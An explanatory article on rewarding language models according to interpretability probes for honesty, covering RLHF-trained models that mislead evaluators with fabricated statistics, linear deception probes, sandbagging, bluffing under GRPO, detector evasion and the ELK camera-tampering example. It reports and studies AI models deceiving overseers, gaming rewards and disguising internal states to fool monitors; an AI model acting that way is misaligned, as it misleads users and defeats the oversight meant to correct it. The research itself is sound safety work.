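# Rewarding AI systems based on their internal states: interpretability signals as training feedback for honesty

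## What it means to reward a model for its internal state

Rewarding an AI system for its internal state is a proposed training method that scores a language model partly on its answer and partly on the numbers it computes while writing that answer. The usual aim is to make the model honest. Developers ordinarily collect people's judgments of a chat model's answers and train the model to produce more of what people approve of. The proposed method would combine those judgments with a measurement of the model's internal computation.

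In *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) described reinforcing an AI system when an examination of its internal state suggests that it is honest and penalizing it when the examination suggests that it is not. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was writing about an imaginary company that expects to build transformative AI within a year and has between six months and two years to prepare safety measures. He listed the idea among several ways of making reinforcement accurate, including splitting a task into pieces small enough for a supervisor to check and having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. He also wrote that researchers had little ability to read internal states at the time. He pointed to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, for sketches of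 how such training might work.

### Answers that a grader cannot check

Researchers want to look inside models because people can approve wrong answers when they cannot check them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. One question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals. The model picked the wrong one of two options and defended it with fabricated statistics presented as quotations, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

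Wen and colleagues had trained this model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard procedure where developers fit a "reward model" to people's ratings and then train the language model to score well with it. Nobody instructed the model to mislead. After training, evaluators accepted its answers more often, by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points depending on the reward model, while the share of correct answers barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The models were small and the evaluators were hurried, so these figures should not be applied to other settings. It is fairly clear, though, that rewarding approval rather than correctness caused the rise, because when the group rewarded correctness itself,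 the resulting model misled people far less often on the questions it got wrong.

A detector of dishonesty might supply information that the hurried evaluator lacks. It uses the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property, such as whether a statement is false, from those activations. Researchers train it on examples with known labels and can then run it on answers that nobody has checked.

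Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a broader reason in his February 2026 post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that developers must train models to behave well in situations where good behavior is hard to specify, and that some requirements may be easier to state in terms of a model's internals, such as the requirement that it act for the right reasons and not only because it recognized a test. Nanda regards the approach as a speculative long-term bet. He expected that leading companies would not use it in their most advanced models in the near future because changing their training systems would take a lot of work.

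### Honesty, accuracy and intent to deceive

Karnofsky defined honesty roughly as giving non-deceptive answers to relatively straightforward questions. He thought it somewhat easier to assess than good values, because in principle one can compare the impression an answer gives a person with the AI system's own picture of the world. But nobody had a settled way to find out what the system "knows".

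In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a model's behavior as a substitute for a direct measure of its belief. They first ask the model about a fact in a situation that gives it an incentive to say something false. They then ask about the same fact several times without pressure to lie, and treat the answer as the model's belief if it stays consistent. They score the model as honest when its statement matches its belief, and the belief as accurate when it matches the truth. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends the listener to accept as true.

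The following cases separate the ideas.

- *Honest but inaccurate.* A model believes that the Great Wall of China served mainly as a symbol, and tells a user so. It is mistaken, but it says what it believes.
- *Accurate but dishonest.* A model believes, correctly, that the poverty rate in the United States was 11.4% in 2020. A user presses it for a more flattering figure, and it states that the rate was below 5%. Its belief is true, but it says something else.
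- *False without intent to deceive.* A user asks a model to say that the Moon consists of cheese, and it does. Statement and belief differ, yet the model is not trying to make anyone accept the statement. Ren and colleagues keep such prompts out of their test for this reason.
- *Deceptive without a false sentence.* An example from Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, can be adapted to show this. A company's finance chief asks an assistant whether anything unusual has happened lately. The assistant's notes record that a software fault recommended age-inappropriate content to minors, and also that app usage rose by 12%. An answer that mentioned only the rise in usage would be true, and the assistant would believe it, but it would leave the finance chief with a false picture.

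Most current measurements miss the last case, lying by omission. Ren and colleagues count only explicit falsehoods, and Cundy and Gleave call a response deceptive only if it directly contradicts information given earlier in the conversation. Both choices make labels more reliable, but a detector built on those labels has no examples of such lies to learn from.

Honesty and accuracy also differ in practice. Across 27 models available by early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). The second correlation may not mean that scale causes lying, since the models came from different companies with different training recipes, and Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores largely to such design decisions. But it is evidence against the idea that models will become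 honest simply by knowing more.

How well a detector works may also depend on the model's intent. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had scored 99.3%, on a scale where guessing gives 50%, on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their own model, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing. That model may have had no internal representation of deceiving anyone, because it had merely drifted towards whatever persuaded people, or the probe may have failed to transfer from one model's flaws to another's. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, but in either case a reward based on this probe would have done little to discourage the misleading answers.

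### How a reward changes a model

In training, the model is a policy, which is a rule π(y | x) that assigns a probability to each possible answer y to a prompt x. A reward is a number that scores an answer. Reinforcement learning draws answers from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the network so that answers scoring above average become more likely and those scoring below average become less likely. The adjustment depends only on the scores, so whatever produced a high score becomes more likely, whether it was a sound argument or an invented statistic.

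Two algorithms recur in experiments with honesty detectors. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced the first, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt from the policy and compares them with one another. Each answer i receives an "advantage"

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

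and training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. The original experiments sampled 64 answers per question.

In a hypothetical group of four answers, two contain fabricated statistics that the grader approves, and each gets a reward of 1. The other two admit uncertainty and get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the fabricated answers have an advantage of +1 and the honest ones −1, and the model learns to fabricate. Suppose that any answer flagged by a detector has 2 subtracted from its reward, and that the detector flags both fabricated answers. The rewards become −1, −1, 0 and 0, and the advantages change sign, so training now favors the honest answers even though the grader still approves the fabricated ones.

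GRPO compares the answers in a group, and *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) notes that the learning signal vanishes when those answers are alike. If a model never samples an honest answer to some question, GRPO has no honest answer to reinforce for that question, however good the detector is.

Most such training also includes a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty grows as the policy's answer probabilities move away from those of a reference model π₀, usually the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. The quantity to maximize is then

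average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for including it. A reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from, so the policy should stay near them, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

They also show that the best possible policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. This policy depends heavily on β. Suppose the reference model gives an honest answer 1,000 times as often as a certain undetectable lie, and the lie earns one point more. With β = 0.5, the best policy still gives the honest answer about 135 times as often as the lie. With β = 0.1, it gives the lie about 22 times as often as the honest answer. Actual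 training may stop well before it reaches this optimum, but the penalty still determines which answer the objective favors.

Preference training starts with pairs of answers and a record of which one a labeler preferred. These choices are usually modeled with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-reward answer's chance to about 73%. RLHF fits a reward model to these choices, then uses reinforcement learning to train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

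The second recurring algorithm, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best policy so that an answer's reward is β × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], plus a term that is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when one compares them. The loss for a pair with preferred answer y₁ and rejected answer y₂ is therefore

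−log σ( β log[π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Reducing this loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the yardstick, so the restraint that the KL penalty provides is part of the formula.

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and doesn't sample from the policy during training, which leaves it little room to explore, as Cundy and Gleave point out. GRPO keeps sampling new answers from the model as it changes, so it can find kinds of answers that appear nowhere in the original data. *DeepSeekMath* reports a related comparison on mathematics problems. Training on samples from the current model worked about as well at first as training on samples from the starting model, but it worked better later, as the two models' answers grew less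 alike. Exploration helps when the reward is right, but it can also lead the model to any gap in the reward.

### Being honest and looking honest

A model can earn a reward for looking honest by being honest, or by changing what the detector reads while it stays dishonest. Cundy and Gleave call these outcomes honesty and evasion. In the group of four answers, suppose the detector catches only one of the two fabrications. The missed fabrication then earns a reward of 1, the caught one −1 and each honest answer 0. The mean reward is zero, and the advantages are about +1.41, −1.41 and 0 respectively. Training pushes the model towards whatever distinguished the missed fabrication from the caught one, and does not directly reinforce the honest answers.

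When Karnofsky made the proposal, he warned that a company that rewards honest-looking internal states may in effect train its systems to obscure and manipulate those states, though he thought the problem might be manageable.

How training can change a detector's score depends on which model's activations the detector reads. A live detector reads the current policy's activations, so training could alter the wording of an answer, the computation behind it, or both. A frozen-copy detector reads the activations of an unchanging earlier copy of the model as that copy processes the policy's text, so only a change in the text can change the score. Cundy and Gleave report their detector results on the original model's activations, which puts their work in the frozen-copy group. Such a reward depends on how the earlier model processes an answer, not on the trained model's own internal state.

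The KL penalty restrains changes in the model's answers more than changes in its activations. It penalizes shifts in the probabilities of answers, so it discourages rewording lies into forms the reference model would rarely produce. It would not penalize a change in activations that left every answer's probability the same.

Karnofsky also described a more cautious use of the same tool, in which the company examines a model's internal state only to test the model, not to train it. Training that has never penalized a model for its internal state has not pushed it to disguise that state, so by default he expected the test to reveal any problems. The exception he gave was a system capable enough to anticipate the test and prepare its internal state for it.

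## Detecting honesty in a model's activations

Nearly all the honesty detectors in this literature are linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations. Probes are easy to build, but finding out what they detect is much harder. Using a probe's output as a reward would reinforce whatever the probe detects, whether or not that is honesty.

### Building a probe

Researchers first collect answers that they can label as honest or dishonest. They may use simple factual statements, ask a model to answer honestly in one conversation and deceptively in another, or pair a true and a false answer to the same question. In some datasets, the model writes the answers. In others, researchers insert an answer into the conversation as if the model had written it. This makes the label certain, but the model did not generate the answer.

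The model then processes each answer while the researchers record its activations. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of activations h for each token, often thousands of numbers long, and researchers must choose which list to use. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that early layers carried little signal and that probes on late layers transferred less predictably to new situations. They used the earliest layer on which a probe achieved at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over guessing. Some groups use the activations for the last token in the answer, while others average the activations over the whole answer.

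The usual next step is logistic regression, which fits

s = σ(w·h + b),

where w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. Here a high score s means that the answer looks dishonest. In a toy case with two activations, h = (2, −1), w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.1, the sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1 and the score is about 0.73. If the answer was in fact dishonest, it adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the total that the fitting procedure tries to reduce. If it was honest, it adds −log 0.27, or 1.31. The procedure adjusts w and b until the average over all labeled answers is as low as possible.

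Finally, the researchers choose a cutoff and flag every answer that scores above it. They should choose it using labeled answers they did not use to fit the probe, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit accidental patterns in its training examples.

### Cutoffs, rankings and probabilities

Suppose a probe gives five dishonest answers the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and five honest answers the scores 0.65, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With a cutoff of 0.5, it flags four of the five dishonest answers (a true positive rate of 80%) and one of the five honest answers (a false positive rate of 20%). Lowering the cutoff to 0.25 catches every dishonest answer but raises the false positive rate to 40%. Raising it to 0.68 removes the one false positive but lowers the true positive rate to 60%.

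Most papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen dishonest answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The ten answers form 25 pairs of one dishonest and one honest answer, and the dishonest answer scores higher in 22, so the AUROC is 0.88. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest answers higher than dishonest ones.

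A probe is well calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 70% of the answers it scores near 0.7 are dishonest. Calibration depends on how common dishonesty is. If only 10 of 1,000 answers were dishonest, a detector that flags 80% of dishonest answers and 20% of honest ones, like the one above, would flag 8 dishonest answers and 198 honest ones. Only about 4% of the flagged answers would be dishonest, compared with 80% in the balanced sample.

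When a reward subtracts a fixed penalty from flagged answers, its effect depends on the true and false positive rates at the cutoff in use. With a penalty c, dishonest answers lose c × (true positive rate) on average and honest answers lose c × (false positive rate). The difference, c × (80% − 20%) in the example, must be larger than the extra reward dishonest answers earn from the grader. A penalty of 2 gives a difference of 1.2, which outweighs a one-point advantage for lying. If training changes the model so that every score halves, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but no answer reaches the cutoff of 0.5 and the penalty never applies. AUROC shows only that some useful cutoff exists. Calibration matters if developers subtract an amount proportional to the score, because the size of each score then sets the size of the penalty.

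AUROC can also mislead because researchers usually compute it over answers to many different prompts, whereas GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. A probe that detected only which prompts tend to elicit lies could have a high AUROC and still give every answer to a given prompt the same score, so its scores would not affect GRPO's comparison.

### Learning without labels

In early work, researchers trained probes on statements that people had labeled as true or false. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) took this approach, and later projects still use its collection of facts. If a probe detects truth, adding "not" to a statement should reverse the probe's classification. But according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes misclassified negations of statements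 the probes had been trained on.

People can also supply labels only for questions they can answer, and the detector would be most useful on the questions they can't. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find knowledge in a model's activations without using labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

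They turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻), and record the activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two groups is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so they subtract each group's average activations to remove it. They then fit a linear probe p that estimates the probability that each text is true, by minimizing the sum of two losses:

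consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, so without the confidence loss the probe could minimize it by answering 0.5 to everything. With both losses, that answer has a total loss of 0.25, whereas probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) to get its final prediction, which is 0.85 for "Yes" in this example. The losses do not determine which end of the scale means "true", since swapping the ends leaves the consistency loss unchanged and can leave a confident probe's total loss unchanged too. Burns and colleagues reported results for the better of the two labelings.

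Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In this case, the activations still contained the right answer when the output had become less reliable.

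Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind then showed, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), that a probe can minimize both losses without detecting knowledge. They take any yes-or-no property of a question, f(q), such as whether the question has an even number of letters, and define a probe by p(x⁺) = f(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − f(q). The consistency loss is then [f(q) − f(q)]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the confidence loss is 0 too, and the probe does as well on both losses as a probe for truth.

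The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does on the task of classifying movie reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to 50%, and in many runs the probe separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert that everyone agrees with, the probe predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. With a model trained to follow instructions, they had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similarly clear effect.

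These prompts are artificial, and supervised probes can also pick up the wrong feature. But labels at least let researchers rule some features out. CCS tends to find whatever feature is most prominent once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the original method implicitly assumes this feature is knowledge. A reward based on the "Alice" probe would train a model to agree with Alice.

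Mallen and colleagues compared the two approaches on "quirky" models, which they had fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In the addition task, the model accepts a sum in Bob's context if the first digit is one too high. They trained probes on easy questions in Alice's context and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check only the easy cases and the model is dishonest on the hard ones.

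The floor was the AUROC of a probe that predicts Bob's errors, 0.53 on average, and the ceiling was that of a probe with correct labels in Alice's context, 0.87. Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 75% of the gap, while CCS recovered 54%. When CCS was trained on all contexts at once, as its inventors intended, it recovered 15%. Labels from easy, trustworthy cases therefore helped considerably, even though the probe never saw an example of Bob's behavior. However, the quirky models had learned to imitate a character who makes mistakes, and a model that conceals information for a purpose may have different internal representations.

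### Probes for deception

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, moved from detecting factual errors to detecting intentional deception. As Natarajan and colleagues describe the method, the researchers insert the same true statement into two conversations. One prompt asks the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other asks it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researchers then train a logistic regression probe on the activations at each token of the statement, except the last five, to predict which prompt the model received. The probe's input therefore covers "The blue whale is the" but not the word that completes the claim. Because the statement is the same in both conversations, the probe has to rely on how the prompt affected the model.

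This probe was trained on simple facts, but it reached AUROCs above 0.96 on more elaborate scenarios, including one in which a model conceals insider trading and one in which it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation ("sandbagging"). However, it sometimes fired on completely honest answers. Parrack and colleagues later found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play.

Those AUROCs were hard to reproduce on other kinds of lie. Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to ten deception datasets, using answers from Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and got an average AUROC of 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to convince the user of something false, but only 0.518 on sandbagging. On MASK benchmark questions where the model is under pressure to misstate a fact it has learned, the AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing. The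 sandbagging figure isn't directly comparable with the original one, because the answers were new, but a developer who applied the probe to a new model could easily see the same drop.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that performance depended mostly on the pair of honest and dishonest prompts, which explained 70.6% of the variation, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. A pair written around dishonesty under pressure raised the MASK result from 0.374 to 0.697. Choosing the best pair for each dataset gave an average of 0.797, while the best single pair gave 0.721. The 0.797 average is optimistic because the researchers picked the best pairs after seeing the test results. They recommend that developers decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. This advice is reasonable for monitoring but less suitable for a reward,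 since training would then discourage only one kind of lie.

The model's activations do seem to contain the information needed to catch each kind of lie. Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested a separate probe on each of their ten datasets, and nine of the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.993. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result in Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on lies told in a setting that inverts the usual expectation of honesty. A probe trained on all these domains together did about as well as the best specialized ones. Training a probe on broad data may therefore help a lot, provided that the data includes something similar to the lies the model tells during its own training.

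A probe can also score well on familiar data by detecting something other than dishonesty. *Rift* (2026) reports that, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a probe trained on lies about geography separated lies from honest answers in science and history with a perfect AUROC of 1.0. But all the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned the template, as the paper acknowledges. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) likewise reports AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but severe fragility when the data change.

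A detector that correctly identifies lies may still provide a bad reward signal for some of them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses a test set in which a model picks an answer that contradicts its belief because the question appears in a harmful context, such as a request for help with a biological weapon. This fits the definition of a lie, but penalizing it could make the model more likely to give the correct answer. Developers would presumably prefer a refusal, but a reward based only on dishonesty does not favor refusing over answering correctly.

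### Belief, truth, intent or wording

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to find out what these probes detect. They gave three models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist. For each question, they collected a true answer from the model in its usual role as a helpful assistant and a false one from the persona. They then ran eight earlier probes and one of their own on the answers.

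In the basic version of the test, all the false answers come with a persona prompt and all the true ones with the ordinary prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score just by recognizing the prompt. The researchers therefore made a second version, in which both answers come after the persona prompt. They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with some other feature. In one, that feature is compliance with instructions. The model has to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets, and the probe is given either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction.

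The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A high value means the probe ranks true answers as more honest than false ones.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same facts under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
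| Replies to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and deceptive answers to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus questions where instructions demand the false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The second column is more relevant to a reward, because answers in a GRPO group share a prompt. Two of the probes that score reasonably well in the first column fall below 0.5 there. The probe trained on DolusChat, Cundy and Gleave's dataset of paired answers, scores about the same in both columns, probably because its training data gave it no way to use the prompt. But it does worst on the compliance test, where it nearly always ranks the wrong answer that follows the instruction as more honest than the right answer that doesn't. In ordinary training data, honest answers usually also follow instructions, and most of these probes seem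 to have learned some mixture of honesty and instruction-following.

The last row shows the probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed. They trained it partly on examples in which the instructions demand a false answer, so that compliance was no longer a proxy for truth. Its perfect score on the compliance test is therefore unsurprising, as they acknowledge. The result with a shared persona prompt is better evidence, since the probe was not trained on these personas. They still expect other features to be confounded with truth. On Gemma 4, a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three special tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt, so it must have been responding to some other feature.

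These results indicate that many probes detect, at least in part, the wording and context that go with lies. It is harder to say whether the better probes detect what the model believes or what is true. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in its ordinary role, so belief and truth coincide throughout their data. A reward for honesty should treat a sincere mistake as honest, and the table can't show whether any of these probes would.

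Role-play raises the question of whether to judge a statement against the model's beliefs or the character's. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says in its ordinary role, even if a user asked for the persona. Their reason is safety, since a false claim can mislead a reader whatever produced it. The MASK benchmark's definition also requires an intent to deceive, so a model that plays a flat-earther in a novel would lose reward under the first definition but not the second. Developers would have to choose between the definitions before collecting labels.

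Intent may be the most useful thing to detect and the hardest to label. Natarajan and colleagues argue that probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions capture the intent to deceive, because the results depend heavily on the choice of prompts and very little on the choice of facts. This suggests that the probes ignore the content of the statement, but they might be detecting the instruction rather than the intent. A model told to deceive could have quite different activations from one that decides to deceive, and ordinary training includes no such instruction. For example, the model that Wen and colleagues trained learned to mislead people without being told to.

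### When the scores move during training

The probes discussed so far were applied to fixed models. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tracked probes while reinforcement learning taught a model to bluff. The probes were not part of the reward, so training did not push the model to evade them.

Their main task is a logic puzzle. The model receives facts, rules and a goal, and must decide whether the goal follows. It can answer DERIVABLE and give a proof, or UNDERIVABLE and list everything that does follow. The reward is b for DERIVABLE, even when the proof fails, and r for UNDERIVABLE, but only if a checker accepts the list. When the goal doesn't follow, answering DERIVABLE is a bluff that always gets b. The honest answer gets r with probability p, the model's success rate at writing a valid list. Bottman and Oblomkov set up the task as a stand-in for code review, where a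 test can confirm that a program has a bug but can't confirm that it has none.

When both kinds of answer appear in a GRPO group, the bluff earns more reward on average if b is greater than p × r. The model's success rate before training is therefore a useful predictor of whether its honesty will collapse. In seven sets of experiments, honesty never collapsed in a run that began with p × r above b. When p × r began slightly below b, the outcome depended on whether the model improved fast enough. With p × r at 95% of b, all four runs with the checker recovered, ending with honest verdicts on 68% to 85% of the unsolvable puzzles. Four comparison runs, which rewarded the honest verdict at random with the same initial average, all collapsed to 1% or less.

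Before training, the researchers fitted a linear probe to tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones. It uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any of its answer, and was 99% accurate on the easier puzzles. The researchers then applied the same probe, without refitting it, to each trained model's own activations. A positive score means "derivable" and a negative one "underivable".

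In the ten collapsed runs on the easier puzzles, the probe's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99. The models still represented the difference between the two kinds of puzzle while answering DERIVABLE to nearly all of them. But underivable puzzles, whose probe scores averaged between −18 and −9 in runs that stayed honest, now averaged between +2 and +13. Derivable ones averaged between +22 and +27. With its original cutoff of zero, the probe classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, in line with the models' false answers.

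The pattern is the same on the harder puzzles, whose proofs go one level deeper, although the probe there was weaker, with 90% accuracy before training. In the six collapsed runs, its AUROC was between 0.895 and 0.953, but its accuracy at the old cutoff fell to between 51% and 66%, where guessing gives 50%. Two other runs ended with honest verdicts on 36% and 47% of the underivable puzzles. The probe's accuracy in those runs was 67% and 73%, so the shift can reduce accuracy before honesty has collapsed.

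One possible explanation is that the probe had always detected both whether a puzzle was derivable and whether the model was about to answer DERIVABLE. Before training, the model almost always gave the correct verdict on the easier puzzles, so a probe fitted then could not separate the two signals. Training would then have changed the signal for the model's answer while leaving the one for derivability in place. Mallen and colleagues had noted the same ambiguity in their own probes, which could in principle have learned either the correct answer or the answer the model would give.

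When the reward uses a fixed cutoff, such a shift can give bluffing a larger advantage than it would have with no detector. For example, with one of the payoffs that led to collapse, b = 0.6 and r = 0.466, and with p = 0.77, the honest verdict earns 0.36 on average. If developers subtract 0.5 whenever the model's verdict contradicts the probe, and the probe is right about 99% of underivable puzzles, a bluff earns an average of about 0.11 and the honest verdict about 0.36, so training favors honesty. If the scores then shift until the probe misreads 90% of those puzzles, a bluff earns 0.55 and the honest verdict −0.09. The bluff's advantage is then 0.64, compared with 0.24 without a detector. The AUROC could stay above 0.9 throughout, so developers who monitored only that number would see little wrong.

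Using the score instead of a cutoff would not solve this. If the model gained the score for answering DERIVABLE and lost it for answering UNDERIVABLE, it would gain 5 points by bluffing on an underivable puzzle with a score of +5. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test either reward, and a penalty that worked from the start might have prevented the bluffing that moved the scores. The risk comes from any other training pressure that moves the scores while the penalty applies.

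Developers can guard against it by checking both error rates at the working cutoff throughout training, using fresh labeled cases and the current model's activations. In these runs, either a new cutoff or a new probe would have restored most of the accuracy. Probes refitted to the collapsed models were 97.5% to 98.8% accurate on the easier puzzles and 88% to 90% on the harder ones. A new cutoff may not always be enough. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a finding by Nabi (2026) that GRPO can change the direction a probe needs to read while refitted probes stay just as accurate. Both repairs also require cases with known answers, which are easy to generate for logic puzzles but scarce for questions that people can't check.

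A frozen-copy detector would have avoided this shift. The probe reads only the prompt, which the frozen copy would process the same way throughout training, so the probe would have stayed 99% accurate on the easier puzzles. But it would reflect what the model represented before training and miss anything the model had learned since.

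## The Eliciting Latent Knowledge proposals

A probe answers one fixed question about a text, such as whether it is a lie. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set a more ambitious goal in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the December 2021 report Karnofsky pointed to. They wanted to train a component, called a reporter, that reads a model's internal state and answers ordinary questions about the world in plain language. They found a possible flaw in every training method they examined in detail, and those flaws show how an honesty detector can go wrong even when no model has learned to evade it.

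### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that guards a diamond. The vault has more sensors and mechanical devices than a person could operate, so an AI system controls them. The core of the system is a predictor, a neural network that takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate highest.

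Some sequences lead to good footage but a bad outcome. A robber might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one, or the system might swap the diamond for a fake. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond, the predictor has to take the picture into account. It "knows" about the tampering in the sense that its internal state contains this information and its prediction depends on it. The people who rate the footage don't have this information.

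More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu worry that a sufficiently capable system could find plans that fool every camera. They would rather not run a system whose search favors such plans.

The reporter is an extra output stage attached to the predictor. It takes in the predictor's internal state and a question, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and gives an answer. The questions are about concrete facts that people readily understand, so labelers don't have to decide whether the model intends to deceive or is playing a role. This avoids some of the labeling problems that affect deception probes.

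The obvious way to train a reporter is on cases that people can judge with confidence. Developers could let a weak AI system run the vault, so that any tampering is easy to spot, and train the reporter to give the answers people give. They would then hope the reporter also answers correctly when a stronger system does something people can't follow.

### Two reporters with the same training score

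Christiano, Cotra and Xu explore what the reporter might learn by supposing that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probability depends on certain others. One variable might represent what is at a particular point in the room, and another the voltage on a wire. They suppose that people also reason with a Bayes net, but with variables such as the location of the diamond. Two very different reporters could then do equally well in training.

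The *direct translator* reports the predictor's latent knowledge by converting the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the points that contain diamond and checks whether they are on the pedestal.

The *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that conclusion as its answer.

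The table shows their answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens | Label from a person | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| A picture hides the theft, and the person declines to judge | None | No | Yes |
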